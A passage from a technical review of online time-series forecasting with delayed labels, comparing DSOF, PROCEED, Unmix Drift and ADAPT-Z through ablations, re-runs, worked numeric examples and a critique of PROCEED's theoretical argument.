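Without the student, the teacher learns directly from both streams, and its error is lower than the full method's in 14 of 27 combinations and higher in 12. It is never worse on ETTh2, where its error is 20 per cent lower with PatchTST at H = 48. But on ECL with PatchTST at H = 1, its average error is about 3,000, against 2.244 with the student. Lau and colleagues found that Transformer backbones on ECL diverge without the student unless the learning rate is very small, so the student's main benefit is to make the method less sensitive to the learning rate.

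### How much the partial labels add

Turning each stream off in turn separates the effect of the pseudo-labels from that of replay. For DLinear on ECL at H = 24, the MSE is 14.705 with neither stream, 13.530 with the fast stream alone, 5.038 with replay alone and 4.737 with both. For PatchTST the same four figures are 16.594, 24.128, 5.109 and 5.169. (Lau and colleagues describe the version with neither stream as delayed gradient descent, but its errors are identical to those of the frozen models.)

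Adding the fast stream to replay lowers the error in 17 of the 27 combinations in this test, raises it in seven and leaves it unchanged in three. The average reduction across all 27 is 1.6 per cent and the largest is 7 per cent. Replay on complete samples therefore produces nearly all of DSOF's gain, and replay is subject to the full H-step delay. Lau and colleagues did not test the fast stream with the observed value alone, so their results don't show whether the pseudo-labels work better than computing the loss only on the known hours.

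Act-Now's results are similar. On the Milan mobile-phone data, the slow buffer cuts the error by 4.2 per cent, and the fast buffer cuts it by a further 1.4 per cent, from 2.233 to 2.201. Continuing to train through the validation period reduces it by 6.8 per cent. The whole framework lowers the error of Liang and colleagues' own network by 2 per cent at H = 24 and 16 per cent at H = 48, compared with freezing it. On noisier phone-traffic data from a Chinese city, the framework is about as accurate as a frozen model.

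*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of coping with late labels and found similar results outside forecasting. Methods that learned from the newer, unlabelled data did not beat a simple model that trained on the labels whenever they arrived. Replaying the stored labelled samples that most resembled the newest unlabelled ones, much as SOLID chooses its training windows, closed the gap caused by the delay.

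### A re-run with a stronger backbone

*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027) retested DSOF with delayed feedback and reported much worse results. With PatchTST on ETTh2 at H = 24, DSOF had an MSE of 9.761, more than three times the frozen network's 2.880.

| | Lau and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Past values PatchTST reads | 96 | 512, if they kept Zhao and Shen's setting |
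| Length of ETTh2 | 14,400 steps | 17,420 steps, on the same condition |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 |
| Frozen PatchTST, H = 24 | 5.213 | 2.880 |
| PatchTST with DSOF, H = 24 | 1.925 | 9.761 |

Li and colleagues say that their baseline settings follow Zhao and Shen's. Their figures for frozen models, gradient descent, OneNet and SOLID++ match that paper's exactly, so they probably copied those rows and ran DSOF themselves. Raw errors from different set-ups are not comparable, so the only meaningful comparison is with the frozen model within each set-up. The two papers disagree completely on that comparison.

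The failure extends beyond one stream. DSOF beats the frozen PatchTST in only two of 15 combinations of stream and horizon, and the frozen iTransformer in three of 15. One of the two PatchTST wins is a near-tie on ETTh2 at H = 96 (6.150 against 6.178), where DSOF's mean absolute error is 80 per cent higher than the frozen model's. But with TCN, DSOF beats the frozen network in 10 of 12 cases and beats gradient descent in nine. The 12 cases exclude Traffic, where DSOF's three errors are identical to those of another method in the table, which looks like a copying mistake.

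The longer input may explain part of the disagreement. In Lau and colleagues' tests, PatchTST under DSOF on ETTh2 at H = 48 had an error of 3.244 with 48 past values, 4.473 with 96 and 5.259 with 192. They suggest that samples with longer windows reach the buffer later, but window length can't delay a sample, because the whole window has already passed when the target begins. Step size is a more plausible reason. In a linear forecaster, one gradient step removes a share of the error proportional to the window length, so a learning rate that suits 96 values acts 5.3 times as strongly with 512. Li and colleagues say they tuned learning rates on the validation data, which weakens this explanation.

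Even in Lau and colleagues' set-up, PatchTST under DSOF was unstable at longer horizons. At H = 96 on ETTh2, its error was 17.363, while DLinear's was 5.609. So the poor results in the re-run probably reflect a real weakness of DSOF with large Transformers, although different settings might have reduced it. The re-run did not test the two streams separately, so it can't show whether the pseudo-labels or the heavy replay caused the poor results.

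The papers also differ in the quality of the frozen model. Lau and colleagues' frozen PatchTST was poor, and on ECL at H = 24 its error averaged 16.6 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A weak model has more to gain from further training. Huang and colleagues, whose own method adjusts a network's internal features, ran DSOF's published code with the same lookback of 96 but trained the backbones on 60 per cent of each stream. Their method had the lowest average error on all 13 datasets. It improved on the frozen models by 2.7 per cent on ETTh2 and 3.7 per cent on electricity, so DSOF must have improved on them by less on both.

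## PROCEED: estimating the shift before forecasting

Labels arrive late, but the lookback window is complete when the forecast is due. Zhao and Shen designed PROCEED to close the gap they had measured between delayed and undelayed updates. It uses the lookback window to change the network's weights before each forecast. This is proactive adaptation, which adjusts the network to the current unlabelled input instead of waiting for forecast errors.

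### The four steps

Let θ_s be the backbone's weights after training on the sample with forecast origin s. At time t, PROCEED does the following.

1. It takes one gradient step on the error for the newest complete sample, (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), which turns θ_{t−H−1} into θ_{t−H}.
2. Two small networks, the encoders, summarise that sample as a list of numbers c_{t−H} and the current input X_t as a list c_t. The estimated shift is δ = c_t − c_{t−H}.
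3. A third small network, the adaptation generator, turns δ into two lists of multipliers, α and β, for each layer of the backbone. They rescale the layer's weights to give θ̂_t.
4. The backbone forecasts from X_t with θ̂_t. PROCEED then drops the multipliers and starts the next time step from θ_{t−H}.

The gradient steps therefore accumulate over the stream, while each rescaling applies to only one forecast. With hourly load data and H = 24, a forecast at noon on Thursday starts from weights just updated using Wednesday noon's forecast. The multipliers are meant to adjust for whatever has changed between those two times.

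Each encoder has two layers and reads one channel at a time. One reads the L + H values of the complete sample, and the other reads the L values of the current input. Each outputs between 50 and 200 numbers per channel, which PROCEED averages over all channels. Zhao and Shen call the result a concept. Its numbers have no fixed meaning, because training adjusts the encoders only to lower the forecast error.

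PROCEED represents the shift as a list of numbers, δ (not the drift per step from the earlier lag formulas), because a single number can only measure how far conditions have moved. The list also has a direction, so two shifts of the same size can lead to different weight changes. Many drift detectors use a single number, such as a rise in forecast error, to decide when to retrain.

The generator computes the multipliers for a layer as

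(α, β) = 1 + W₂ · sigmoid(W₁δ + b)

where the sigmoid squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. W₁ reduces δ to a few dozen numbers, and W₂ expands them into one multiplier for each input of the layer (α) and one for each output (β). W₂ starts at zero, so every multiplier starts at 1 and an untrained generator leaves the backbone alone. The weight that connects input i to output j becomes

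θ̂_ij = α_i · β_j · θ_ij

### A 2-by-2 example

Suppose the encoders output only two numbers and the layer has two inputs and two outputs. Let c_{t−H} = (0.2, 0.5) and c_t = (0.6, 0.4), so δ = (0.4, −0.1). Let W₁ = (2, −2) and b = −1. The sigmoid's input is then 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, and its output is 0.5. If W₂ holds the numbers 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0, the multipliers are

α = (1.2, 0.9) and β = (1.1, 1.0)

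The table shows their effect on a set of weights.

| Weight | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 | 0.66 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.20 | 0.24 |
| input 2 to output 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 | 0.396 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the input (1, 2), the layer's output changes from (1.3, 2.2) to (1.452, 2.04). Multiplying the inputs by α, applying the original weights and multiplying the outputs by β gives the same result, so the weights never need to be overwritten. After the forecast, the layer goes back to using the original weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 without scaling.

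If δ were zero, the sigmoid would output 0.27 and the multipliers would be α = (1.11, 0.95) and β = (1.05, 1.00). So PROCEED can rescale the weights even when it estimates no shift.

Rescaling also limits what the adaptation can do. A weight of zero stays zero, and the product of the two diagonal weights divided by the product of the other two stays at 6.25 for any nonzero multipliers. PROCEED can strengthen or weaken a layer's existing inputs and outputs, but it cannot change each weight independently. In a one-layer linear forecaster, α scales how much each past hour counts and β scales the forecast for each future hour, so a β of 0.8 on Saturday's working hours would lower those forecasts by a fifth.

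The restriction greatly reduces the number of parameters. If δ has 100 numbers and the backbone has a million weights, a single linear map from δ to every weight would have 100 million parameters. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the direct map needs 26 million parameters, while the generator needs about 36,000 with a bottleneck of 32 numbers. Zhao and Shen also share W₁ and W₂ among layers of the same type, so only b differs between those layers.

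### Why shifts and not concepts

A simpler design would skip the subtraction and generate the multipliers from c_t alone. Zhao and Shen argue that this fails when the stream reaches conditions absent from the training data, because new concepts fall outside the training range while the shifts between concepts tend to recur. Suppose the city's load ranged from 400 to 500 megawatts in the training period and reaches 600 two years later. The model has no training samples for learning which weights suit 600 megawatts. But the load rose by 40 megawatts from Sunday to Monday every week in the training data, and it can do so again at the higher level.

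A plot of the encoders' outputs for ETTm1 at H = 24 supports this. Many of the online concepts lie away from all the historical concepts, but far fewer of the online shifts lie away from all the historical shifts. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not preserve distances faithfully, so it is suggestive at best.

A version of PROCEED that uses only c_t, without the subtraction, has an MSE 6.5 per cent higher than the full method on PatchTST and 1.2 per cent higher on iTransformer, averaged over the three horizons. On PatchTST, almost all of the difference comes from ETTh2 (21 per cent) and ETTm1 (10 per cent). On Weather, ECL and Traffic, the two versions are within about 1 per cent of each other. The subtraction therefore matters a lot on the ETT streams with PatchTST, and little elsewhere.

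The design also assumes that the right weight change depends on the shift and not on the starting point. Electricity load can violate this assumption. A temperature rise from 0 to 15 degrees reduces heating and lowers the load, but a rise from 15 to 30 degrees increases air conditioning and raises it. If the encoders measured temperature, both rises would give the same δ and therefore the same multipliers. The adapted weights could then differ only because of the backbone's own weights, which gradient descent may have moved by different amounts in winter and in summer.

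### Training on shuffled history

Historical samples in time order contain only the shifts that actually occurred, and neighbouring samples barely differ. Zhao and Shen therefore shuffle the samples, so that a January window can follow one from June. Each jump between samples is an artificial shift, and PROCEED learns which weight changes lower the forecast error after it.

PROCEED trains in batches for speed. For each sample, it computes the shift from the average concept of the previous batch, generates the multipliers and makes a forecast. It then uses the average error over the batch to update the backbone, the encoders and the generator together. Because multiplying a layer's inputs and outputs is equivalent to rescaling its weights, one copy of the backbone can process the whole batch even though each sample has its own multipliers.

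The averaging weakens the claim that PROCEED learns from shifts between pairs of samples. In a batch of 32 shuffled samples, the average concept varies only 18 per cent as much as a single sample's concept and accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in δ. Because this reference is almost constant, δ in training is close to the sample's own concept minus the historical average.

In deployment, δ is measured against a single sample from H steps ago instead of the training average. Suppose a hot August day follows a run of hot days. In training, δ would be large because the day is far from the average, and the generator would learn the weights for hot weather. Online, δ is the difference from the day before, which is close to zero, so the generator hardly responds to the heat. This is harmless if the gradient steps have already fitted the backbone to August. If the backbone has not yet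 adapted, which is likely because late labels slow learning, the slow part of the change stays uncorrected. The formulas imply this weakness, but its effect on forecast accuracy in real streams is unknown.

### Why the adapter stays fixed online

PROCEED trains only the backbone during deployment. The adapter, which consists of the encoders and the generator, keeps its weights from the end of training. One reason is that the true values for the current forecast do not exist yet, so there is no way to check whether its multipliers were right.

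The other reason comes from a small difference between the four steps above and how PROCEED runs. Training never requires the backbone to forecast well by itself, and some of its skill may end up in the multipliers, so Zhao and Shen keep the adapter switched on in the first step too. The adapter estimates the shift from the previous training sample to the newest one and rescales the backbone's weights, and the error of the resulting forecast drives the gradient step. If that error also updated the adapter, the adapter would learn only from shifts between samples one step apart and might overfit them, although it has to handle shifts over H steps.

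That is a sound reason not to train on one-step shifts, but an adapter could learn from longer ones without any leak, with the usual delay. At time t, the samples from origins t − 2H and t − H are both complete, and the shift between them spans H steps. Freezing the adapter avoids the risk of overfitting the stream, but it also prevents PROCEED from learning online about kinds of shift that were missing from the training period, which is the first fifth of the data on the benchmark streams.

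### Reported results

Zhao and Shen tested PROCEED on the five benchmark streams with TCN, PatchTST and iTransformer at horizons of 24, 48 and 96, averaging three runs. Compared with the frozen backbones, PROCEED lowered the error by 42.3 per cent for TCN, 10.3 per cent for PatchTST and 12.9 per cent for iTransformer. These percentages average the reductions in MSE and mean absolute error. TCN's gain is large largely because the frozen TCN performed very poorly on ECL and Weather.

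PROCEED's error was 12.5 per cent lower than FSNet's, 13.6 per cent lower than OneNet's and 6.7 per cent lower than SOLID++'s. It had the lowest mean absolute error of the online methods in 43 of 45 combinations of backbone, stream and horizon. But a TCN with PROCEED had a lower mean absolute error than a frozen PatchTST in only five of 15 cases, all on ETTh2 and ETTm1.

The next table shows the effects of ordinary gradient updates and the proactive step separately, using MSE averaged over the three horizons.

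| Stream | PatchTST, frozen | PatchTST, gradient descent | PatchTST, PROCEED | iTransformer, frozen | iTransformer, gradient descent | iTransformer, PROCEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.387 | 3.765 | 3.468 | 5.237 | 4.506 | 4.216 |
| ETTm1 | 0.681 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.543 |
| Weather | 1.021 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 1.205 | 1.140 | 1.017 |
| ECL | 5.064 | 4.899 | 4.732 | 5.003 | 4.965 | 4.752 |
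| Traffic | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.352 |

Removing the proactive step raises PROCEED's error by an average of 4.9 per cent for PatchTST and 7.3 per cent for iTransformer. On ETTh2 and ETTm1, gradient descent accounts for between two thirds and five sixths of the total improvement over the frozen model. The proactive step accounts for most of the improvement on Traffic, and also on Weather and ECL for iTransformer.

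The proactive step helps less at long horizons, although the longer gap should leave more shift to correct. The table below shows how much PROCEED reduces mean absolute error relative to gradient descent, averaged over the five streams.

| Backbone | H = 24 | H = 48 | H = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| PatchTST | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| iTransformer | 7.2% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

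PatchTST's gain at H = 96 comes almost entirely from Traffic. Its average gain on the other four streams is 0.8 per cent, which could be chance with three runs per result. TCN's advantage on Traffic, by contrast, grows with the horizon, from 9 to 13 per cent. Li and colleagues later re-ran PROCEED and got somewhat weaker results.

Training on partly observed targets as well adds little to PROCEED, just as it barely helped gradient descent. With those extra samples, PatchTST with PROCEED has an MSE of 0.420 on ETTm1 at H = 24, about 8 per cent lower than with gradient descent on the same samples. In most cases, PROCEED with one complete sample per update beats gradient descent with all H samples.

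PROCEED adds a modest amount of computing time. On Traffic, Zhao and Shen found it faster than FSNet, OneNet and both versions of SOLID. In Li and colleagues' measurements on ECL, PROCEED takes 41 milliseconds for one update and forecast with iTransformer, compared with 16 for gradient descent, and 31 milliseconds with PatchTST, compared with 19. The extra milliseconds make no difference when data arrive every ten minutes or every hour.

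### Is the gain a response to drift?

The version without the proactive step is the gradient-descent baseline, with identical scores. The effect attributed to the proactive step therefore includes the effects of every difference between PROCEED and a plain backbone, and some of those differences are unrelated to drift.

PROCEED's encoders receive more history than the forecaster does. As Li and colleagues point out, the current input X_t is the last L steps of the newest complete sample. That sample runs from v_{t−H−L+1} to v_t, so it contains every value in X_t plus the H values before them. With PatchTST's 512-step window and H = 24, the inputs to the two encoders share 512 of 536 values. The shift δ is therefore a fixed function of the last L + H observations. A TCN reads 60 values, while the encoders receive 156 at H = 96, so part of PROCEED's gain with a TCN may come from the extra history.

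Some of PROCEED's gain may also come from other channels' information. PatchTST forecasts each channel separately, while PROCEED's concepts average over all of them. On Traffic, this gives each road sensor's forecast a summary of all 862 sensors. The proactive step lowers MSE there by 7.5 per cent for PatchTST and by 4.5 per cent for iTransformer, which already models relationships between channels.

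Traffic is also the dataset where drift least convincingly explains PROCEED's gain. Zhao and Shen conclude from the mean absolute error that Traffic and ECL have no significant drift between a forecast and the sample just before it. Yet on Traffic the proactive step improves PatchTST far more than ordinary updating does. Most likely, PROCEED makes PatchTST better at forecasting traffic in general, which is useful but isn't adaptation to drift. Comparing PROCEED with a plain PatchTST that is given the longer window and a summary of all channels would show how much of the gain remains.

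### The argument in the appendix

Zhao and Shen also give a theoretical argument that PROCEED can lower the error. They adapted the argument from *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (2022), which trains a recurrent network to predict the weights a model will need in the next period.

An untrained adapter leaves the weights at θ_{t−H}. Training moves the adapter towards its best possible setting, so the adapted weights θ̂_t should be closer to the optimal weights θ*_t than θ_{t−H} is:

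‖θ̂_t − θ*_t‖ < ‖θ_{t−H} − θ*_t‖

The proof then assumes that the distance between two forecasts always lies between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between the weights that produced them. According to the proof, these two multiples approach each other near the optimum, so the weights closer to θ*_t must give a forecast closer to the optimal one, and therefore a smaller error.

The proof's opening inequality assumes that a trained adapter moves the weights in the right direction on new data, which is what the proof needs to establish. The support for this assumption is the authors' stated belief that most online shifts resemble shifts in the training data. The proof also uses θ*_t for both the best weights for forecasting Y_t and the weights that a perfectly trained adapter would produce. These are the same only if the past values determine the best weights for the future.

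The claim about the two multiples is false even for a linear model with two weights. If the forecast is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and the input is (1, 2), adding 2ε to θ₁ and subtracting ε from θ₂ leaves the forecast unchanged, while adding ε to θ₁ and 2ε to θ₂, a move of the same length, changes it by 5ε. The lower multiple is therefore zero however small ε is. Continuity guarantees that small changes in the weights have small effects, but not that moves of equal length have equal effects.

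Neural networks have the same problem in a stronger form. In *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) studied networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. If the last layer's weights are all zero, the output is zero whatever the other layers contain. They also construct a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero everywhere in a bounded region, but any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit. Two forecasters can therefore have almost identical outputs and weights that are very far apart, so no positive multiple of the distance between their weights is a lower bound on the distance between their outputs.

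The final step has a gap as well, because a forecast that is closer to the optimal forecast can still have a larger error. Suppose the true load is 10, and the forecast is 9.5 with the optimal weights, 11 with the unadapted weights and 8.5 with the adapted ones. The adapted forecast is closer to the optimal one (1.0 away, against 1.5), but its error is 1.5, while the unadapted forecast's error is 1.0.

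Zhao and Shen claim only that an improvement is possible. This is true, and their experiments support it better than the proof does.

### What the current input can reveal

Because the adapter is fixed and uses only the last L + H values, two moments with the same recent values get the same multipliers. On the first Friday after the factory drops its Saturday shift, δ, α and β are therefore the same as on earlier Fridays, and PROCEED still forecasts a busy Saturday. No method that relies on past values alone can anticipate a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes before it affects those values.

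Drift detectors that work without labels share this limit. They look for drift by monitoring changes in the distribution of the inputs (*Flexible and Efficient*, 2025), so they miss a change that appears only in the labels. They can also react to a harmless change, such as the meter's recalibration.

Once Saturday's quiet hours enter the window, δ can change. The multipliers are likely to improve the afternoon's forecast only if the training period contained similar mornings, for instance on public holidays. Otherwise the generator receives an input unlike those it was trained on, and there is little reason to expect its multipliers to help.

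Averaging over channels adds another obstacle. If the factory were one of ECL's 321 clients, the average would shrink the change in its features to 1/321 of its size. The resulting multipliers would apply to all 321 clients, including the 320 that had not changed.

Zhao and Shen suggest that when the input window is at least twice as long as the horizon H, the encoder of the current input could also learn how one stretch of length H develops into the next and extrapolate to Y_t. PatchTST's window holds 21 such stretches at H = 24 and five at H = 96. TCN's holds two, one and none at the three horizons, from shortest to longest, yet its gain from the proactive step barely falls, so for TCN at least, extrapolation can't be the main source of the improvement.

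PROCEED can forecast poorly when an old pattern returns, even though this should be its best case. *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) separates recurring drift, where an old pattern comes back, from emergent drift, where a new one appears. On Traffic, the series returns to an earlier pattern around time steps 7,500 and 7,700. PROCEED makes a large error there and does worse than a simple model of the weekly cycle. These are selected moments from a stream on which PROCEED does well overall. But they fit the way it computes δ, since a reference from H steps ago contains little information about a pattern last seen weeks earlier.

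## Other ways to adapt ahead of the labels

PROCEED averages its features over all channels before it compares the current input with the newest complete sample. A newer method, Unmix Drift, makes the comparison before averaging over channels, which it does last. Other researchers correct the features inside the network instead of its weights, or try to forecast the drift.

### Unmix Drift: compare first, average last

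Unmix Drift, from Li and colleagues, follows the same four steps as PROCEED. The main change is in how it estimates the shift.

1. Decompose. Two encoders turn the current window and the newest complete sample into a list of features for each channel. For each feature, a small network combines the values from all channels into K non-negative numbers, the responses of K learned components. Each response divided by the sum of all K is that component's share.
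2. Compare. The method subtracts each component's share in the complete sample from its share in the current window.
3. Aggregate. It adds up these K differences, giving more weight to the components whose responses changed most.

The network learns how to combine the channels, so a change at a single client may shrink less than it does in PROCEED's average. The components may not match any physical cause of drift.

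For one feature, let a_k be component k's response to the current window and b_k its response to the complete sample. The component residual is the change in share:

r_k = a_k / (a_1 + … + a_K) − b_k / (b_1 + … + b_K)

The weights come from the responses before the division into shares. The relative change in component k is |a_k − b_k| / (a_k + b_k). The salience φ_k is the length of the list of relative changes over all features, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The weight and the final signal are

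w_k = exp(φ_k/τ) / (exp(φ_1/τ) + … + exp(φ_K/τ))

signal = w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour the most changed component. The signal has one number per feature, and the generator converts it into multipliers.

All the main experiments use K = 2, which did best in a test of K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on three combinations of stream and backbone. With two components the shares add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses, and r_2 = −r_1. The signal becomes

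(w_1 − w_2) r_1 = tanh((φ_1 − φ_2) / 2τ) · r_1

This is a signed direction, r_1, multiplied by a gate between −1 and 1 that approaches 0 when both components have changed by similar relative amounts. The table shows four cases for a single feature with τ = 0.5.

| Old responses | New responses | r_1 | Relative changes | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
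| 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 | −0.25 | 0 and 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same signal, although a different component grows in each. The weighted sum treats the components alike, so the generator can tell them apart only if they leave different patterns across the features. In the third row the components swap places, the largest change in shares in the table, but the signal is zero. Li and colleagues note that similar salience suppresses the signal. They present the method as a way to preserve differences between components, but with K = 2 the last step removes much of that detail.

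### How much of the gain comes from the signal

One ablation gives the two components equal weights. With K = 2, this makes the signal zero at every step, so the generator produces the same multipliers for every forecast. This version is a useful control because it cannot respond to the current window. The table gives MSE averaged over horizons of 24, 48 and 96.

| Stream | iTransformer, gradient descent | iTransformer, no signal | iTransformer, Unmix Drift | PatchTST, gradient descent | PatchTST, no signal | PatchTST, Unmix Drift |
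|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.506 | 4.342 | 4.180 | 3.765 | 4.466 | 3.746 |
| ETTm1 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| Weather | 1.140 | 1.023 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.068 | 0.984 |
| ECL | 4.965 | 4.806 | 4.691 | 4.899 | 4.863 | 4.680 |
| Traffic | 0.368 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.349 |

With iTransformer, the full method's error is 7.8 per cent lower than gradient descent's, and the error of the version without a signal is 5.5 per cent lower. About 70 per cent of the gain therefore does not depend on the current input. Differences in training are a likely source of that part. Li and colleagues tuned their own runs and trained their modules on the validation data, while their gradient-descent figures match Zhao and Shen's exactly.

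The signal matters more with PatchTST, where the error is 3.8 per cent lower than with gradient descent if the signal is used and 4.1 per cent higher if it is not. Traffic is an exception, where the version without a signal scores 0.356, about the same as PROCEED (0.358 in the same set of experiments). Drift is therefore not needed to explain PROCEED's gain on Traffic.

Another ablation keeps only the component with the higher salience. With K = 2, this sets the gate to 1 or −1, so a tiny change in salience can reverse the signal. The error rises by 6.7 per cent on average with iTransformer, and from 4.680 to 17.960 with PatchTST on ECL.

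### A second test of anticipation

Li and colleagues compared Unmix Drift with PROCEED and the feedback-only methods on the same five data streams, three backbones and three horizons that Zhao and Shen used. All updates wait for complete labels, except in DSOF's fast stream. Unmix Drift has a lower MSE than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7 per cent on average. A proactive method has the lowest MSE in 37 settings, Unmix Drift in 36 of them and PROCEED in one.

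The 2.7 per cent gap between Unmix Drift and PROCEED is measured against a new run of PROCEED, whose errors are on average 4.1 per cent higher than those Zhao and Shen published. The two runs of PROCEED therefore differ by more than the two methods do. Compared with the published PROCEED figures, Unmix Drift has lower error in 28 of the 45 settings, but its average error is 1.1 per cent higher.

On average, the re-run's errors are 0.5 per cent higher than the original's for iTransformer, 4.2 per cent higher for PatchTST and 7.4 per cent higher for TCN. The largest differences are for TCN on Weather, where the re-run is 15 per cent worse at H = 24 and 30 per cent worse at H = 96. Poorer tuning of the re-run or more favourable choices in the original could produce such gaps, and the two can't be told apart from the tables.

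Unmix Drift's largest reported improvement over PROCEED is 12.0 per cent, with TCN on Traffic at H = 96. The PROCEED score there, 0.574, is one of the three that duplicate DSOF's and may be a copying mistake. Against the published PROCEED score of 0.511, Unmix Drift's 0.505 is an improvement of about 1 per cent.

The next table shows how much each version lowers MSE relative to gradient descent, averaged over the five streams.

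| Backbone and horizon | PROCEED, published | PROCEED, re-run | Unmix Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, H = 24 | 8.1% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| PatchTST, H = 48 | 4.6% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| PatchTST, H = 96 | 2.8% | −3.0% | 1.8% |
| iTransformer, H = 24 | 8.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| iTransformer, H = 48 | 6.3% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| iTransformer, H = 96 | 6.2% | 6.0% | 7.1% |

For PatchTST, the gain shrinks as the horizon grows in all three columns. In the re-run, PROCEED beats gradient descent on all five streams at H = 24 but does worse on three of them at H = 96. Unmix Drift's remaining gain at H = 96 comes from Traffic. Averaged over the other four streams, the method is slightly worse than gradient descent. For iTransformer, the gain also shrinks from H = 24 to H = 48 but then stays about the same.

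The worst case for anticipation is PatchTST on ETTh2 at H = 96.

| Method | MSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| PROCEED, published | 5.555 | 0.849 |
| Gradient descent | 5.770 | 0.864 |
| Unmix Drift | 6.032 | 0.858 |
| Frozen model | 6.178 | 0.891 |
| PROCEED, re-run | 6.828 | 0.926 |

PROCEED is the best method on this stream in the published run but worse than no adaptation in the re-run. Its two scores differ by 1.273, twice the gap between the published score and the frozen model's. Because the runs differ this much, a single published result is weak evidence about whether anticipation works at such a long horizon. Unmix Drift has a lower mean absolute error than gradient descent but a higher MSE, so it probably makes a few large errors.

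The evidence for anticipation is better at short horizons, since both versions of PROCEED and Unmix Drift beat gradient descent there on average. But the control without a signal shows that beating gradient descent doesn't prove a method has anticipated anything.

### ADAPT-Z: correcting features

ADAPT-Z, from Huang and colleagues, leaves most weights unchanged and adjusts the features the network computes from its input. It splits the network into an encoder f, which turns the input window into features z_t = f(X_t), and a head g, which turns the features into a forecast. It then adds a correction u_t to the features, so the forecast becomes g(z_t + u_t).

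Huang and colleagues argue that drift usually comes from hidden factors, such as the state of the economy, that affect many measurements at once. If one feature tracks such a factor, shifting that feature can account for a change that would otherwise require adjusting thousands of weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) support part of this argument in *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees*. They prove that giving a forecaster such hidden variables lowers the smallest error it can achieve, and that the benefit grows as the variables are identified more precisely.

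Moving u_t by gradient descent on late errors, the baseline described earlier, gives the same correction for every input. ADAPT-Z uses a small network A, the adapter, instead:

u_t = A(z_t, G_t)

G_t is the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features, averaged over the 24 newest complete forecasts. It indicates the direction in which the features should have moved, while z_t describes current conditions. Each input first passes through its own linear layer, because the gradients are much smaller than the features. As labels arrive, the method also updates the adapter (learning rate 0.0003) and the network's last layer (0.00003).

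ADAPT-Z computes the gradient G_t from the uncorrected forecast g(z), so past corrections don't affect it. This input therefore can't cause the overshoot described earlier for stored errors. The online updates still can, but at these learning rates they change the weights slowly.

In the running example, the batch used to compute G_t at midnight on Friday contains forecasts issued from 1 a.m. on Thursday to the start of Friday. Their targets cover only Thursday and Friday hours, so the gradient contains no information about the factory's first quiet Saturday, a week earlier. The adapter's slowly changing weights may retain some.

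Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for correcting a few features instead of adapting all the weights, which they call conceptual rather than rigorous. One term in their error bound grows with how far the best settings move over the stream, and the settings for a few features should move less than a million weights would. But another term measures how well the best settings can fit the data, and a few feature corrections can fit less than a full set of weights can. The bound also assumes that labels arrive without delay.

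### Results on thirteen datasets

The test covers four datasets from electrical transformers, four sets of road-sensor readings, and weather, solar power, traffic, electricity and exchange-rate data. The three backbones are iTransformer, TimesNet and SOFTS, a network that mixes channels through a shared summary. The results are averages over horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps.

ADAPT-Z lowers the frozen model's MSE on every dataset, by 5.5 per cent on average. The reduction is 1.0 per cent on exchange rates, 12.4 per cent on ETTm1 and 12.6 per cent on solar power. These gains are smaller than many in the earlier studies, partly because the frozen model is better trained. The averages also include H = 1, where the delay is only one step.

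Detailed results for iTransformer on five datasets show that the gain varies with the horizon. On electricity, weather and two sets of road-sensor data, the average gain falls from 5.9 per cent at H = 1 to 5.2 per cent at H = 24 and 3.9 per cent at H = 48. On solar power, the gain rises from 11 to 26 per cent. Solar output has a strong daily cycle, but the researchers do not specifically explain the increase.

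The comparison's main results come from one random seed, so small differences between methods may be chance. Huang and colleagues also trained PROCEED's encoders only on the validation data, as they did with their own adapter. PROCEED was designed to learn shifts from the whole training history, so the comparison probably understates its performance.

Correcting the output of any of the three Transformer blocks lowers the average error on the five datasets by 7 to 9 per cent, but correcting the raw input raises it by 14 per cent. The best block varies with the dataset, and there is no rule for choosing it in advance.

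### The objection to long test streams

Huang and colleagues train on the first 60 per cent of each dataset, validate on the next 10 and test on the last 30. They object to the usual split, which tests on 70 or 75 per cent, because an operator would almost certainly retrain the model during such a long deployment. In ETTh2, which has 17,420 hours of data, a 75 per cent test set covers about 18 months.

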